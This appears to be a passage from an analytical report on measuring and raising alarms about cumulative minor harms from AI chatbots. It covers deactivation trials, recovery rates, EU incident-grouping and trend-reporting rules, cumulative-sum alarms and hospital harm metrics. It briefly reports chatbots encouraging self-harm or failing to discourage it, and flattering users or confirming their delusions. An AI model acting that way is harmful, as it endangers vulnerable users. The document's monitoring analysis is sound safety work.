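Taking the AI away is the most direct test of recovery. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for activity on other devices.

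During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who gave up AI for the whole period. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change measurably. Some had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have asked ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's effect on these users was therefore at least partly reversible within two weeks, and it may not have been accumulated damage. If an assistant makes people lonelier by replacing small everyday contacts, the harm is the current lack of those contacts, and it ends when they resume.

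The follow-up fits the recovery equation less well. Most participants were free to use AI again for two weeks, and 442 of them then answered another survey. If r were 0.1 per day and people had gone back to their old habits, the difference between the groups should have shrunk by about three quarters, but it was 0.16 standard deviations, no smaller than before. Perhaps the break had changed people's habits. Those who had given up AI for longer said they were still using it less, but the logs some of them shared showed no significant difference. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group (26 percent) than in the two-week group (14 percent), which may have distorted the comparison.

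Zhao and colleagues also checked who benefited most. If damage were permanent, it should depend on both how much people use AI each day and how long they have been using it. If it faded within weeks, only recent daily use should matter. Loneliness fell more in people who had older ChatGPT accounts, while daily use made no difference, which fits neither version of the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their lives. However, participants reported their own daily use, and inaccurate answers could have hidden an effect.

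In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those using chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. Use a year earlier had no significant direct link to well-being once the researchers controlled for current use and earlier well-being.

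The recovery equation predicts this. At r = 0.1 per day, damage from a year ago would no longer be measurable, and past use would matter only because heavy users tend to remain heavy users. If every conversation did permanent damage, then of two people who now chat equally often, the one who chatted more last year should be worse off. But Zhang and colleagues measured current use and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to chat more. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and the users most harmed by chatbots may have been among them.

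### Measuring the recovery rate

| Study | Did researchers vary the exposure? | Did they follow the same people? | Did they measure effects after exposure ended? | Did they measure benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | Only user ratings |
| Glickman and Sharot, face task | Yes, the source of the answers | Yes, for 300 trials | No, only between exposures | Yes, with an accurate AI |
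| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, the AI's style | Yes, for three weeks | No | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, the AI's warmth | Yes, for four weeks | Only after a single conversation | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Only topic and mode, not time spent | Yes, for four weeks | No | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Yes, 19 doctors with different patients | No | Yes, detection with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, two weeks or one day without AI | Yes, for about five weeks | Yes, during the break | Yes |
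| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, for about a year | Not separately | Yes |

Only Zhao and colleagues both randomly assigned the amount of exposure to AI and measured people while that exposure was suspended. Their participants had already been using AI for at least a month, and often much longer, so the trial shows how an existing effect changes but not how it built up.

A trial designed to find r would do both. Researchers would expose one group to a minor harm for several weeks, compare it with an unexposed group, and then stop the exposure and compare them again. If E₁ is the difference between the groups at the end of the exposure and E₂ the difference t days later, then

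r = ln(E₁/E₂) / t

For example, if the difference is 0.20 standard deviations at the end and 0.05 two weeks later, r is about 0.1 per day. If the difference is still 0.20 after two weeks, r is zero, and the Palmgren-Miner rule's assumption of permanent damage holds for at least that long.

Detecting a small lasting harm takes a large trial. By the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), a trial needs about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, and more than 6,000 in each group to detect one of 0.05. Suppose a harm shrinks from 0.20 standard deviations at the end of the exposure to 0.05 two weeks later. A trial with 400 people in each group could detect the initial harm but miss what remained, and researchers could wrongly conclude that everyone had recovered completely. The remaining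 quarter might be permanent, and repeated exposure could still add to it.

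## Alarms that act on a running total

Suppose a company decides to investigate its chatbot once users have reported 1,000 minor harms. At ten reports a week, the count will reach that limit in a little under two years, even if everyone considers ten a week acceptable and the chatbot hasn't changed. The plain Palmgren-Miner damage sum, D, has the same defect when used as an alarm. Nothing in the rule lowers D, so any steady rate of harm, however low, eventually brings it to 1.

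Engineers can accept a total that never falls because metal doesn't heal and parts are replaceable. When an axle reaches its permitted sum, the railway scraps it and starts a new count for its replacement. But users may recover between harmful events, so an alarm for minor AI harms needs a way to lower the total or an expected rate to compare it with. Alarms of this kind already exist for banks, medical devices and vaccines.

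### Several small incidents that count as one

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) extends this to some failures that are too small to report individually. Under Article 8(2), recurring incidents count as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

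- At least two of them happened within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Taken together, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such groups every month, although microenterprises and some other firms are exempt. The European Commission reasons that repeated small failures with the same cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

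An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a certain kind of malicious intrusion or passes at least two other thresholds. It passes one of these if it affects more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10 percent of those using the service. It passes another if it costs more than €100,000, as Gomez and colleagues note.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, and a fault in its AI fraud filter blocks payments three times in one spring. Each failure affects a different 40,000 customers and costs the bank €40,000, which is below both thresholds. Together, the three failures affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them.

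If the same 40,000 customers were blocked each time, the number of affected clients would presumably still be 40,000. Only the cost would pass its threshold, so the bank would not have to report the failures unless they passed another threshold too, even though each customer had been blocked three times.

The six-month window acts as a crude recovery rate, since an incident counts in full for six months and then stops counting. A fault that recurs every seven months would therefore never form a group.

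Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024) shows that EU cybersecurity rules contain nearly the same test. Under the provision in Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), financial firms report a group of recurring incidents in aggregated form. A regulator could therefore receive a single report about thousands of minor AI harms.

For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as the same cause. The pattern criterion that Gomez and colleagues based on DORA allows a shared technical fault, capability or context. If a chatbot confirms two users' delusions, the cause might be one faulty update or a general tendency to agree with people. The two cases might never be grouped under a narrow definition, while a broad one would put nearly every flattering reply into a single major incident that never ends. Grouping may also help against people who split misuse into small steps that each look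 harmless.

### A rise above the expected rate

Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017) requires makers of medical devices to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

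Each manufacturer states in advance how many such incidents it expects over a given period and how it will test for an increase. According to the European Commission's draft guide, *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), the manufacturer should compare worldwide data with thresholds from its own risk analysis. Authorities can make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act. The rules may change, because the Commission proposed a revision in December 2025 that was still in progress in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

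This approach avoids the main defect of a plain damage sum, because a steady, expected rate of minor incidents never triggers a report. It also gives the manufacturer a lot of influence over the alarm, since one that predicts many incidents will rarely exceed its prediction. When a new type of minor incident appears, the manufacturer analyses it and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission explains that the new type then counts as expected and becomes part of the baseline. An AI developer under a similar rule could treat a certain amount of flattery as normal from the day of release.

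Whether an increase is statistically significant depends on how much the counts normally vary. Suppose a developer expects 100 minor incidents in a quarter and records 130. If incidents occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. A count of 130 is then three standard deviations above the expected number, which would rarely happen by chance.

Real counts of AI incidents vary much more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variance in its monthly data was 12 to 14 times the mean, whereas the two are equal for independent events. (For self-driving cars, the figure must describe news reports, because the database never had more than four separate incidents in a month.) With a variance of 12 times the mean, the standard deviation in the example is about 35, so 130 incidents would be unremarkable.

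Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, applied to fresh data every month, has a 46 percent chance of at least one within a year. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains that monitoring a medical product this way requires a correction for the repeated testing. The US Food and Drug Administration often uses a test designed to make this correction.

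### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for factories that inspect their products continuously. It keeps a running total, like the Palmgren-Miner rule, but subtracts an allowance in every period and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of events in week t, and S is the cumulative sum, which starts at zero. The allowance k is unrelated to the exponent in Basquin's law. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h.

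Suppose a company normally receives 10 reports of minor harm a week and chooses k = 12 and h = 10. In a typical week, S would fall by 2, so it stays at or near zero. If the rate rises to 14 a week, S grows by 2 a week on average and reaches h after about five weeks. The table gives a week-by-week example.

| Week | Reports | Change (reports − 12) | Cumulative sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
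| 2 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | +4 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 15 | +3 | 11 (alarm) |

No single week here looks alarming. The total reveals the rise because most weeks from the fourth onwards are slightly above the allowance.

Without the floor at zero, a quiet year at 10 reports a week would bring S down to −104. If the rate then rose to 14, the company would wait about 57 weeks for an alarm instead of five.

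A lower limit catches a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The figures below are approximate and assume that reports arrive independently.

| Limit h | Average delay after a rise to 14 a week | Average time between false alarms at 10 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| 20 | 10 weeks | 110 years |

Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 35 times rarer. The longer delay is well worth accepting if a few more weeks of minor harm do little damage. It would not be acceptable for severe harms, but the company should act on a single severe event anyway.

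The trade-off gets much worse if the reports vary as much as those in Abraham and colleagues' data. With an average of 10 reports a week and a variance of 120, a limit of 10 on the running total would cause a false alarm every month or two. A single week with 22 reports would set off the alarm, and one newspaper article about the chatbot could produce that many. The company would have to raise the limit and accept a longer delay, or count something steadier than complaints.

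What the alarm detects depends on how the company chooses k. If k is slightly above the usual rate of harm, the alarm detects an increase, and a harmful rate that has always been there never sets it off. The company could instead base k on the rate of harm that people can recover from, but it would need to know that rate. The alarm would then resemble a damage sum with recovery, except that it subtracts a fixed amount each week rather than a share of the existing damage.

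The designs respond differently to the same reports:

| Situation | Plain damage sum | DORA grouping | Trend reporting | Cumulative sum, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10 a week, tolerable | Alarm eventually | Alarm if six months of reports together count as major | No alarm | Only false alarms |
| Steady 10 a week, too harmful | Alarm eventually | Alarm if six months of reports together count as major | No alarm if the maker expected it | Only false alarms, unless k is lowered |
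| Sudden rise from 10 to 14 | Alarm somewhat sooner | Alarm somewhat sooner, if at all | Alarm if the rise is significant and affects the risk | Alarm after about 5 weeks |
| Rise of 1 a week each year | Alarm eventually | Depends on the six-month total | Perhaps none, if the maker keeps updating its forecast | Alarm within a few years |

### Finding harmed groups in individual reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alarm for groups that report harm unusually often, because a rise in total reports doesn't show who is being harmed. The alarm requires knowing each group's share of all users. As reports arrive, software keeps a running count for each group and flags any group that sends in far more than its share.

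The threshold rises with the total number of reports. Suppose the investigators track 29 groups and want to know whether one that makes up 10 percent of users sends in more than 1.5 times its share of reports. They accept a 10 percent risk of ever wrongly flagging any group. With the more cautious of Dai and colleagues' two simple counting tests, the software flags this group if it sends in about 224 of the first 1,000 reports, or about 1,740 of the first 10,000. The required share falls from 22 to 17 percent because chance matters less as reports accumulate.

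A group can also be overrepresented in the reports because its members are more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues account for this by assuming a limit on how much more willing they are. If a group sends in at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, the group suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. Nobody can check the assumed limit from the reports alone.

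Dai and colleagues tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Depending on the settings, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have raised an alarm between late February and late April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. But they already knew which side effect to look for. An AI developer would have to monitor many possible harms at once, and each additional one would raise the risk of a false alarm or require a stricter threshold.

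The second test used mortgage applications from 2019, with simulated complaints from applicants three large lenders had rejected. In the hardest version, people with weak finances were the most likely to complain, although the researchers were looking for unfair refusals of people with healthy finances. At one setting, the fastest method raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had suffered only 5 percent more unfair refusals than average. A slower method needed 1,688 complaints, but the groups it flagged had suffered 71 percent more than average. A fast method can therefore flag the wrong groups, which is a more serious error than raising an alarm too early.

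Dai and colleagues' method detects only unequal harm, so it would miss a chatbot that harmed every group equally. It also doesn't add up the harm to each person, so ten reports of bad conversations from one person count the same as one report each from ten people in the same group.

Collecting reports is of little use for this purpose unless someone analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the American vaccine database, which officials continually monitor for patterns, with the database of complaints about financial companies, which is used mainly to resolve individual cases. According to the paper, there is no known enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in the financial complaints.

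### When public counts follow the news

The alarms described so far need counts that rise when harm rises. Abraham and colleagues checked whether the AI Incident Database provides such counts. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, so the state's reports were a much more complete record to compare with the database.

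From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the companies reported 0 to 22 collisions a month. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be chance.

The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", first from the database and then from the mandatory reports. The two assignments matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Californian officials would have learned almost nothing about the rate of collisions from an alarm based on the database. The database may work better for other harms, but minor psychological harms get even less press coverage than collisions.

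Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should interpret the counts. They identified from the incident reports when the company Cruise began and ended its robotaxi service in California, and matched these dates to two shifts in the mandatory data. But they already knew the industry's history, so this doesn't show that an expert panel could have recognised the shifts as they happened.

Their other case, deepfakes, has no mandatory record. After adjusting the counts for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software, they found a lasting rise in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the adjusted level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean, but no month reached the outbreak threshold of two standard deviations, so an alarm based on single months would never have sounded. A cumulative sum suits this kind of small, persistent shift. The adjustment is rough, however,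 because it measures popularity by how many programmers bookmarked the software on GitHub, which is a poor measure of how many people use it.

### More harm or more use

AI use changes so fast that a fixed baseline soon becomes meaningless. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

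| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two thirds while their share of conversations fell by almost half, so an alarm would have sounded only if it tracked the total. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", but they give this only a 59 percent probability because they had to extrapolate from a few figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT. They add that a harm that is mitigating in this sense can still be large and growing.

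A company can adjust a cumulative sum for usage by setting the allowance at k reports per million conversations. If k is 12, the allowance is 12 reports in a week with one million conversations and 24 in a week with two million. The adjusted alarm tests whether the product is becoming more harmful per conversation.

A damage sum needs the number of bad responses each user received, which neither the total nor the share gives. If three times as many people had the same number of conversations each, the average user received fewer bad responses in 2025 than in 2024, but if the same people had three times as many conversations, the average user received about 1.7 times as many as in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of users who seek such support stayed the same and that growth came from new users, so their estimate can't be used to tell which happened.

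Users' willingness to report harm also changes. Suppose 200 users a week suffer a minor harm and 5 percent of them report it, which gives 10 reports. If publicity raises the share to 7 percent, the company receives 14 reports a week and the cumulative sum sounds an alarm after about five weeks, although no more people are being harmed. If users get tired of complaining, a real rise goes unnoticed. Under-reporting does less damage to the alarm if it is constant, because a 40 percent rise in harm then still produces a 40 percent rise in reports. For harms too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies.

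### A proposal for hospitals

Hospitals could review a sample of cases instead of depending on complaints. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker propose a measure called P(harm), the estimated probability that an encounter involving AI leads to harm of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Each estimate applies to one version of an AI model in one clinical task. Independent reviewers judge the encounters, and analysts adjust for how ill the patients were.

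The proposal covers five ways in which small failures might accumulate:

- AI and clinicians disagree about complex patients.
- Clinicians trust the AI too readily.
- Clinicians lose skills, or never acquire them.
- AI gives patients bad advice about whether to seek care.
- Many hospitals rely on the same model and share its errors.

P(harm) is a probability per encounter, not a running total, so a hospital would have to track it over time and decide when to act. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker suggest that the hospital could then recalibrate the AI, return to an earlier version or retrain staff. They present the five pathways as hypotheses and acknowledge that P(harm) doesn't show how much harm the AI caused without a valid comparison group.

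Small changes would also be hard to detect. If the probability of harm rose from 0.4 to 0.6 percent after an update, a hospital would need to review about 20,000 encounters from before the update and 20,000 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Several hospitals could share the work, but only if they used the same version of the AI for the same task.

Both authors declare commercial interests. Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded and holds shares in two companies, Massive Bio and AEQUIS AI, and is named as an inventor on four issued or pending AI patents. Thaker is affiliated with the company Bayta Systems. These interests are a good reason for someone else to test the definition and choose the limits, though they don't make the definition wrong.

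### Setting a tolerance

For ongoing problems such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues recommend tolerance-based monitoring, in which a regulator acts when harm exceeds an agreed level. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way, and the Bank of England requires firms to state how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

The proposal has three steps, taken in order. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies are comparable. Developers would then measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Regulators would set the alarm only after that, and it could respond to a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a fixed level. If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

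A cumulative sum could detect a sustained increase, but deciding whether a steady rate should trigger the alarm requires a judgement about what rate is acceptable. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm with a baseline of 0.07 percent would stay silent unless the figure rose, while one with a tolerance of 0.05 percent would go off immediately. Regulators would also need to know how common these signs are among similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

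### Who could keep a total for each person

A company can run most of these alarms using weekly totals, which reveal little about any individual. A damage sum for each user is much more intrusive, because the company would have to link a person's conversations over months and rate them for signs of delusion, dependence or distress. Sharma and colleagues examined each Claude conversation separately to avoid this kind of tracking.

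The company could avoid some of the intrusion by having software rate each conversation, add the rating to a score that fades over time, and store only the score. It could then publish how many users are above a certain level without keeping a history of what they said. But a number that estimates how close someone is to a breakdown would still be sensitive, and an insurer or employer might want it.

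A running total is harder to keep for people who use several products. If a user has damage sums of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 from three chatbots, the total is 1.1, but each company sees a user well below the limit. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers share anonymised data to find patterns across products. This would show if the same harm was rising everywhere, but companies could not add up one person's scores without some way to recognise that person.

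Separate alarms for every user would also produce many false ones. With a limit of 20, the cumulative sum in the earlier example gives a false alarm about once in 110 years. If a company ran an equally reliable alarm for each of a million users, it would get about 175 false alarms a week. Any automatic response would therefore have to be mild enough to do little harm when the alarm is wrong. A chatbot could challenge what the user says more often, or suggest talking to a friend. Locking the user's account or calling the police would need much stronger evidence.
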